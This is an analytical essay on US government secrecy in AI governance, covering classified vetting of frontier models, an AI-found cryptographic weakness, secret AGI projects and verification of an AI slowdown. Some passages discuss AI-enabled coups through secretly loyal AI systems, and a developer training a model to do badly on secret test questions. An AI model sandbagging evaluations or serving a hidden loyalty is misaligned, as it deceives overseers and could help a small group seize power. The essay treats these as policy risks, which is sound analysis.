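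**Whistleblowers** with clearances have a protected route to Congress under a 1998 law. An intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The committees received it only after a public row.

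The definition of an urgent concern covers serious problems, abuses and breaches of the law, but not differences of opinion about policy. An engineer could probably use this route to report that an agency had hidden a model's dangerous failures, but probably not to argue that the agency should not be building the model. Employees who suffer retaliation must mostly rely on inspectors general and other officials within the executive branch to remedy it.

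### Who should set the limits?

EPIC objects that NSPM-11 promises to respect civil liberties without telling agencies how to do so. It also criticises the memorandum for referring to the rights of "American citizens", since the Constitution and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had already attacked Biden's memorandum, arguing that companies' AI systems are already opaque and that national security secrecy would make them more so. The government might, for example, classify the training data or order companies to keep their algorithms secret. This objection applies to both presidents' policies, because the public could not check whether agencies followed even the best internal rules.

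The administration defends its approach by arguing that the chain of command provides accountability. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful, and they answer to an elected president. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum and notes that experts from both parties have long wanted a human to be responsible for every use of military AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) even describes the memorandum and a June order on testing models before release as a move towards caution.

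If somebody finds out what went wrong, a chain of command makes it clear who is to blame. But everyone in it answers to the same president, who can also dismiss oversight officials. Horowitz accepts that the approach works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so.

Nguyen, the former NSA official, argues in his assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that Congress should set the limits. He would put NSPM-11's main safeguards into the annual defence and intelligence bills, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and money for independent evaluation. A statute would be harder for the next president to discard than a memorandum. But a law that bans only "unlawful" surveillance would add little, because such surveillance is already illegal. Congress would have to settle questions that Anthropic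 tried to settle by contract, such as whether an agency may use a model to profile Americans from data it has lawfully bought.

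## Does secrecy make government involvement in AI safer or more dangerous?

Since June 2026 the US government has had a formal process for examining powerful AI models before their release. Security officials largely run it, and they keep most of its rules secret. They have also used secrecy to handle a discovery that could weaken the encryption protecting the internet.

### Vetting by unpublished rules

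President Trump signed the order behind this process on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government may help to choose. Officials may therefore see a model well before the public does.

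The order rules out mandatory licensing only in a limited sense. Under the text published by the White House, nothing in "this section" authorises a licensing requirement, so the government keeps its other powers. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline days after releasing them.

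The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had approved. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo, reported by The Information, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed to the request, and released the model to the public in July. A company that declines a voluntary test might reasonably wonder whether the government will respond with export controls.

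Those interventions were public, so outsiders could argue about them. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, studied Amazon's analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed, according to WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He may have been wrong, but the government had to defend its decision against an informed critic.

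Later decisions have been harder to examine. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian Commerce Department unit that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites unnamed people for this and adds that CAISI was still testing models internally. Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Neither they nor the companies have to release a review's results or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

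*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued four agencies to obtain the framework and related records. The group argues that the government could use the framework to influence which models reach the public and who gets them first. A White House spokesperson replied that officials would not "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

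On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" among them. The government claimed exemptions for this document covering classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

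Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions. A developer could train a model to do badly on them, and an adversary could learn which attacks worry the government most. But Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on, and disclosing the legal authority seems unlikely to help a foreign hacker.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December), reports that the NSA vets unreleased models more thoroughly than it has disclosed and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The claim comes from one outlet relying on unnamed sources, and VandeHei does not identify the models or say when officials intervened. Some of them could be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which were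 already publicly known.

In July a White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves or rejects model releases and said that companies decide their timing, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. That statement and VandeHei's account could both be literally true if officials objected in private and the companies then held their models back. If VandeHei is right, this is the first well-reported case of a government directing AI developers without disclosing it.

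VandeHei approves of how the government has handled this, and a private objection may well have kept a dangerous model off the market. But the administration was fighting Anthropic in court for much of the same period. Without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a dangerous release, favoured a competitor or punished a company they disliked. The vetting also has a large gap. According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers in August that it would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

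### The encryption episode

Much of the internet's security depends on RSA, a public-key method from the 1970s, and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer method that does the same job with shorter keys. Both rely on mathematical problems that seem too hard for ordinary computers to solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer could solve them, though nobody is known to have built one. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore published "post-quantum" replacements based on different problems, and organisations have been slowly switching to them.

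In the summer of 2026, at least three companies told the NSA and CAISI that their AI models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei names Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed part of this on the record. In a joint statement of 5 December, published on OpenAI's website, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had promptly told the government. They withheld the dates of the discoveries, so the summer date for the first conversations rests only on VandeHei's account.

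The government then asked the companies to hold back, but news organisations disagree about what it wanted:

- VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did.
- The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).
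- The Financial Times reported that the NSA wanted only small, clearly defined teams to do the research, in close coordination with the agency. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises the story.

A suspension would stop the discoveries, while a restriction to approved teams would let them continue and give the NSA an early view of each one. The companies did not mention any request in their statement. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, and the news agency AFP took this as a sign that the companies were still running tests.

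The secret held until late November. On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist, wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells", and rumours spread quickly. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives a dated account of the next ten days.

Part of the confusion came from a second discovery. Anthropic had privately shown outside cryptographers new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of one paper's title. By the next morning somebody had worked out the title, and Anthropic published the papers that evening, 30 November. The new attack needs a quantum computer and is much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. A group of more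 than 20 cryptographers agreed that it fell far short of breaking the standards.

Two days later, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. It said these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat", Arab News reported. The agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

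On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices issued a calmer statement, saying recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That night OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and others urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "something" and could not give all the details. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that he told one person to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate danger.

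The warning and the reassurance can both be true if the weakness is real but expensive to exploit, which would fit VandeHei's report that the companies would need a lot of computing power to break anything. "Widespread" may also have been a careful choice of word, since it doesn't rule out a rich government attacking a few valuable targets.

### What the secrecy protected, and what it cost

Replacing the encryption used across the internet takes years, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw within days. Britain, the United States and the European Union had been aiming to protect important systems by about the end of 2030. If the AI companies had published their methods in the summer, anyone with enough chips could have tried them while most systems were still exposed. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei. These are good reasons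 for secrecy, and the companies still haven't published their methods.

They are weaker reasons to hide the existence of a problem. The NSA itself warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later. An embassy or hospital that heard about the weakness in August could have started protecting its new messages then. Anything it sent over the old systems until December might one day be readable.

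The delay lasted between three and six months, which is short compared with a change that takes years. Officials also needed time to check the discovery and prepare advice, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. The delay therefore probably did only modest harm. But OpenAI and Anthropic evidently think time matters, since they now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first intended.

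The NSA also had a conflict of interest. It protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that few people know about is both a danger and an opportunity. For months, the agency could have used the discovery to read foreign messages, though no public evidence shows that it did. It warned the public far sooner than in the 1970s, when it wanted IBM to keep quiet about differential cryptanalysis. But two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggested that others soon would too, so the NSA could not have counted on keeping this secret for long.

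Some people blamed the secrecy for the panic. The mathematician Elliot Glazer wrote that Anthropic and everyone else involved had caused unnecessary alarm by keeping its lattice results quiet for weeks. Mowshowitz replied that critics had seen a harmless paper and wrongly concluded that nothing else was going on. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, mostly blamed people who speculated instead of waiting for the papers.

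Knodel's defence works well for the lattice papers, because outside experts had read them in advance and published an assessment almost at once. Nobody outside a small group can assess the discovery that worried the NSA, so the public has to trust the same agencies and companies about how serious it is. As a partial remedy, the outside cryptographers have suggested that AI companies could share which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent. That would help defenders choose stronger encryption, although a list of the systems that resisted would also give attackers some idea of which ones had not.

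The episode also led to something close to a secret slowdown. An intelligence agency asked companies to stop or restrict dangerous research, and the public still cannot tell exactly what it asked for or whether the companies complied.

### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The reporter VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies as a group, although the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

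The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is to build a system for AI companies to report hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The charter reportedly also raises the question of whether the law should require companies to report such incidents (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

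This gives the intelligence agencies several roles that can conflict. They want to use the best models as soon as possible, and NSPM-11 made that policy. The NSA also decides which models need special scrutiny, and the man who oversees the NSA now leads the federal effort on AI policy. An official in that position might pay more attention to models that could break into American networks than to models that help agencies watch people.

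The practical argument for the arrangement, made by VandeHei, is that only the NSA has the staff and skill to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. That may be true of encryption, but it exaggerates the NSA's advantage on AI in general, since CAISI was testing models well before the June order and OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. The task force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that a task force without legislation behind it would produce lasting safeguards.

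### The case for building advanced AI in secret

So far the secrecy has mainly concerned models that companies built. Some people expect the government to go further and take over the development of the most advanced AI, or secretly run it jointly with companies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). A foreign agency that stole a model's weights would have the model without spending the billions of dollars on computing needed to train it. A stolen training method could be almost as valuable. Aschenbrenner thinks that no company can keep such secrets from Chinese intelligence without the government's help. He also argues that a country with a large lead has time to be careful. A developer that is two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault and still be ahead, while one that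 is two months ahead would fall behind.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the American consultancy Gladstone AI examined what such a project would require and found that AI laboratories and data centres were poorly protected against spies and saboteurs. In one scenario, an attack costing roughly $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. Gladstone argued that builders need to design security into a site from the start, because it is very hard to add later. These findings support strict protection for chips, weights and staff, whether or not the public knows the project exists.

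Secrecy does not always stop theft. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the American public and most of Congress, but Soviet spies inside it passed on the design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

The argument about a lead also depends on what those who have the lead do with it. Nothing forces them to spend six months on safety, and people cannot press them to do so if they do not know the lead exists.

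### The case against

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, answered this kind of proposal in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the first developer of AGI to keep the system secret for months while using it to speed up the developer's own research. During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted, and an even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Working closely together under pressure to stay ahead, these people might persuade each other that a worrying test result was not serious.

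Outsiders sometimes catch things that insiders miss or play down. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic was progressing somewhat faster than the company had reported. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House asked the two companies in September to keep new models from British government testers until it could make sure American systems were secure. That may have reduced the chance of a leak, but it also excluded one of the few groups with the skill to find faults the American testers had missed.

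Supporters of secret development can reply that a closed project can still have critics. The United States has two rival laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and their staff review each other's work in secret. A secret AI project could likewise employ a separate team to attack its models and report to Congress. Such a team would help a good deal, and any secret project should have one. However, reviewers with clearances may depend on the project for their careers, and they cannot easily go public if their superiors ignore them.

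Kokotajlo also worries that AI could help someone seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes how this could happen. Seizing a country by force normally requires the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A leader with very capable AI systems might need far fewer people. The systems could be openly loyal to that leader, or somebody could secretly train them to be. A small group might also have exclusive access to systems that are better at hacking, planning or designing weapons than anything its opponents have. Secrecy makes the last two dangers worse, because fewer people can inspect the training and potential opponents do not know what they are facing.

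Aschenbrenner replies that leaving AI to private companies could be worse, because a chief executive answers to far fewer people than a president does. A government has courts, elections and a military chain of command. This is a fair argument against relying on companies alone. But courts, voters and most members of Congress can restrain only what they know about, so a government that hides the whole programme loses much of the oversight that made it the safer choice.

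Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting and risk, argued in 2026 for more transparency about AI research. With regular figures on how quickly a developer's internal models are improving, for example, outsiders could learn of a sudden jump months before a release. The same figures could also help competitors, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment for that reason. Complete silence is also risky, because a rival government that cannot judge the size of a programme may assume the worst.

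### Secret details and secret programmes

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments mostly concern different information. Arguments about theft mostly concern technical details, such as a model's weights or a method for breaking encryption, which few critics of secret development want published. Arguments about unchecked power mostly concern whether a programme exists, how capable it is and who controls it. The balance between the benefits and dangers of secrecy therefore varies a lot with the kind of information, though the following judgements are rough.

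| Information | Harm from publishing it | Loss to outsiders from hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large, since anyone could run the model | Small, if independent testers have access |
| A way to break encryption | Large until defenders have switched | They cannot check how serious it is |
| New training methods | Rivals catch up faster | They find it harder to judge safety |
| Abilities of the best unreleased model | Rivals may speed up | They get no time to prepare |
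| Rules and legal basis for vetting | Small, if test questions stay secret | They cannot tell whether officials act fairly |
| Existence and leadership of a programme | Rivals may start their own | They lose almost all ability to restrain it |

From 2 December, the government and the companies took roughly this approach to the encryption problem. They admitted that a weakness existed and told people how to protect themselves, but kept the method secret. That secrecy will also become less necessary, because the method will be much less dangerous once most organisations have switched. A secret programme has no such end point, and the people running it can always find a reason to delay disclosure for another year.

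The distinction is imperfect, because admitting that something is possible can reveal a lot. Hackers now know that a search for weaknesses in common encryption is likely to succeed, and they know from Prince's remark about RSA and elliptic curves where to look. Similarly, announcing that a secret model could do most AI research would encourage rivals to build one. A government might reasonably delay such an announcement for weeks or a few months while it secured the model. But the longer it waited, the more control a handful of people would have over how the model was used.

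The NSA currently keeps secret far more than the details of how it vets AI models. Officials could keep their test questions classified and still publish the rules, the legal authority and the number of models they examined, delayed or opposed each year. US intelligence agencies already release annual figures on their surveillance orders without naming the targets. China would learn very little from similar figures on AI models, but Congress could use them to see whether a voluntary process had become compulsory in practice.

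## Why do secret programmes make a slowdown harder to agree and keep?

A government that already runs secret programmes could use their buildings, budgets and security-cleared staff to break a slowdown agreement. Its rivals know this, so they may refuse to sign, or may abandon a deal that nobody has broken.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if the others catch and punish it. If they catch it with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Compliance is worth zero, so a state does better by cheating whenever p is below G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. A state would then expect to gain from cheating if it put the risk of discovery at 20%, but not if it put the risk at 30%.

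An established secret programme lowers p, the chance that a project is detected, because guards, cover stories and unexplained spending are already normal in such a programme. Keeping the project short lowers it further. If foreign spies had a 5% chance of discovering a project each month, they would have a 26% chance over six months but only 14% over three. An agency that already had a data centre full of chips could skip the months of construction, when spies are most likely to notice something.

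L depends on whether the other states act on what they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In this example, if the other states punished only half the violations they detected, they would need to detect 50% of cheating to deter it. If they punished only a quarter, a state that was certain to be detected would still be no worse off cheating than complying.

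Political scientists have worked out a fuller version of this calculation. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that can work on a forbidden weapon in each period of an agreement. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λB − k

Secret work is harder to deter when it can succeed quickly, which is a problem for a slowdown in a field that moves as fast as AI. Suppose a deal creates a value of 10 for a country, which the other side can withdraw if it detects secret work. Succeeding in secret is worth 40 more to the country than being punished, and each period of work costs it 1. If the work has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side needs a 22% chance of detecting it in that period to deter it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required chance of detection nearly triples, to 63%.

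The model assumes that a state reveals a new weapon as soon as it has one, to gain bargaining power. But a state might prefer to hide an AI system that was good at breaking into networks, while still benefiting from the deal. In the slower example, hiding the system would raise the required chance of detection from 22% to 33%.

A very strict AI slowdown would need more monitoring than a looser one, because a small secret programme would give a bigger advantage over countries that complied. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons. A complete ban needs more monitoring than a limit of 100 weapons, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power much more when the other side has none.

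### Why finding nothing does not settle it

An honest state can find it very hard to prove that it has no secret project. Suppose its rivals think there is a 20% chance that it has one, and their search would find a real project 60% of the time. Out of 100 such states, 20 would have a project, and the search would miss 8 of them. The 80 states without a project would also pass, so 8 of the 88 states that passed would have one. A state that passes the search would therefore still have about a 9% chance of having a secret project.

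This assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. In practice it would, because a cryptocurrency mine can look like an AI data centre and a data centre can run lawful commercial models. False alarms make both possible results less informative:

| False alarm rate | Chance of a project after a clean search | Chance of a project after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% |
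| 30% | 13% | 33% |

False alarms mainly reduce how much an alarm can be trusted. At a false alarm rate of 10%, four in ten accusations would be against a state that had done nothing wrong. False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest state could still be punished. If that risk were 10%, the detection threshold in the earlier example would rise from 25% to about 33%. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but acknowledge that these make a deal harder to sustain.

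A second clean search would reduce the 9% to about 4%, but only if it could find what the first one missed. Repeating the same satellite survey would not help much if the rival had put its chips underground. A government that started out more suspicious, at 50%, would still put the chance at 29% after one clean search, and intelligence agencies tend to be suspicious of each other.

An analyst who believes that a search had almost no chance of finding a secret project has no reason to be reassured when it finds none. In 2002, for example, American intelligence analysts relied almost entirely on assumption when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. They thought Iraq was so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996.

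### Inspectors see more than they came for

In Coe and Vaynman's model, more intrusive inspection would always solve this problem if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race, so some level of inspection, short of perfect, would be enough to support a deal however tempting it was to cheat.

Real inspectors learn more than whether the host is cheating. A visit to a military base can show where its defences are weak, and the visiting side may then do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to deter cheating but limited enough to keep the host safe. If the inspecting side needs more access than the host can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

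In Iraq in the 1990s, weapons inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites tied to his security, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

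Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could watch a battleship being built over several years, so no country had to admit inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required visits to factories, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

The United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on inspections in the 1980s, when they negotiated the INF Treaty, which banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that the United States could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled for narrower access, including the use of a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

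The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is not rare. The cases do not show how often the problem was decisive, because Coe and Vaynman chose them to test the theory across very different conditions, and because states had other reasons to distrust each other. Iraq was also an extreme case, since its opponent was plotting a coup.

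An intelligence agency's data centre would probably be among the hardest places to inspect. The chips that might be training a forbidden model could be in the same hall as intercepted messages, lists of targets and tools for breaking into foreign networks. An inspector who learned which country's messages the agency could read would do serious damage, even if the agency had kept the agreement. Forbidden training is also hard to recognise from outside. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest for technologies that look alike in their military and civilian versions and are widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. AI chips fit that description well.

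Politics can change how dangerous inspection seems. Soviet leaders accepted INF inspections after deciding that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. Vaynman's 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or unrest can make arms control possible. The conflict between inspection and secrecy may therefore ease at times, even if the technology stays the same.

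### A pause that leaves the agencies free

A slowdown could bind the companies that build the most advanced AI but not state programmes. The clearest example so far of a developer slowing down is voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

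*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, if every American developer stopped for six weeks and China did not, the United States would lose 12% to 23% of its lead. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

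Anthropic's decision does not limit intelligence agencies, which could keep adapting the models they already have or train their own. A longer pause across the industry might help them, because companies would have idle chips to rent out and researchers with less to do. Foreign governments would recognise this, and might suspect that a pause by American companies was cover for a state project.

Amodei also proposed laws to slow the whole industry, including risk assessments for commercial models, compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators based inside companies. The government would block the training of models above certain levels of ability until safety caught up. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei offers these rules as a minimum. As described, they apply mainly to companies, so an agency training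 a model for itself could probably continue training it unless Congress expressly included the government's own projects.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a certain level of ability. That definition would cover intelligence agencies as well as companies. The group, which forecasts AI development, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules, although its longer plan puts an international agreement first. Starting at home is easier, but a domestic law that exempted government agencies would give China little reason to copy it.

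Anthropic has suggested the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for an international slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said that the leading laboratories would all need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The comparison suggests that governments would need to be bound too, since the INF Treaty bound two governments and their armed forces and would have achieved very little if it had bound only missile manufacturers.

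Britain's proposal has a similar gap. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* proposes that people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public. The announcement does not mention military or intelligence systems. Its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, could in theory cover them, but its practical duties apply to "developers", and the only developers it describes are companies.

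The Compact is still at an early stage, so governments could add state programmes later. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, few people know what form the Compact will take, and it would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Britain might not push to include state programmes. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a new government that has increased its commitment to its own military AI plans. The Compact will therefore probably exclude secret programmes, at least in its first version.

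Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the state's own use of AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, so either country could secretly train a model of any size without breaching it.

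### Can openness make a race worse?

States could reduce suspicion by publishing as much as they safely can, but some models of technology races suggest that this could backfire.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

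Armstrong and his co-authors then compare what happens when teams know nobody's skill, only their own, or everyone's. Their model gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Conditions | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less, lower enmity (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

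Complete ignorance is always the safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind gains little from taking a risk. But governments usually know roughly how good their own programmes are, so it is more useful to compare the last two columns for them.

When every team's skill is public, the leader cuts corners on safety if a rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own skill, the weakest teams take the most risks, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. Secrecy can therefore be safer between bitter rivals, while openness is safer when teams are less hostile and closer in skill.

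Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the model more realistic by adding luck. In the earlier version the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, a state with performance k₁ beats a rival with performance k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is a constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10.

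When m is low, a lead does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so few states cut corners. As m rises, the race becomes more dangerous in most cases, and openness goes from reducing the danger to adding to it. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, openness is safer until m reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time, and secrecy is safer above that. With openness, a state that is far behind can see this and give up the race, but two evenly matched states can also see that a little less caution might win it.

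Emery-Xu and colleagues found examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 set off a space race between two states that were only months apart. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not join a race, partly because they did not know how far it had got. These cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it, because other cases might have supported a different theory.

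It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Leading American companies are only months apart, and publishing capabilities is most likely to intensify a race when rivals are this close. But outsiders disagree about whether a lead of a few months would be decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated talk of rapid, certain progress can make states less careful. Another race model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, suggests that hostility also matters, because when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

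These models also offer little evidence about whether states can agree to stop, because the teams in them choose how safely to race but cannot sign and verify a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. A slowdown would require only some of the information that could intensify a race. States would need to know whether a rival was training AI models above the agreed limit, but not how good its best existing model was.

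### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

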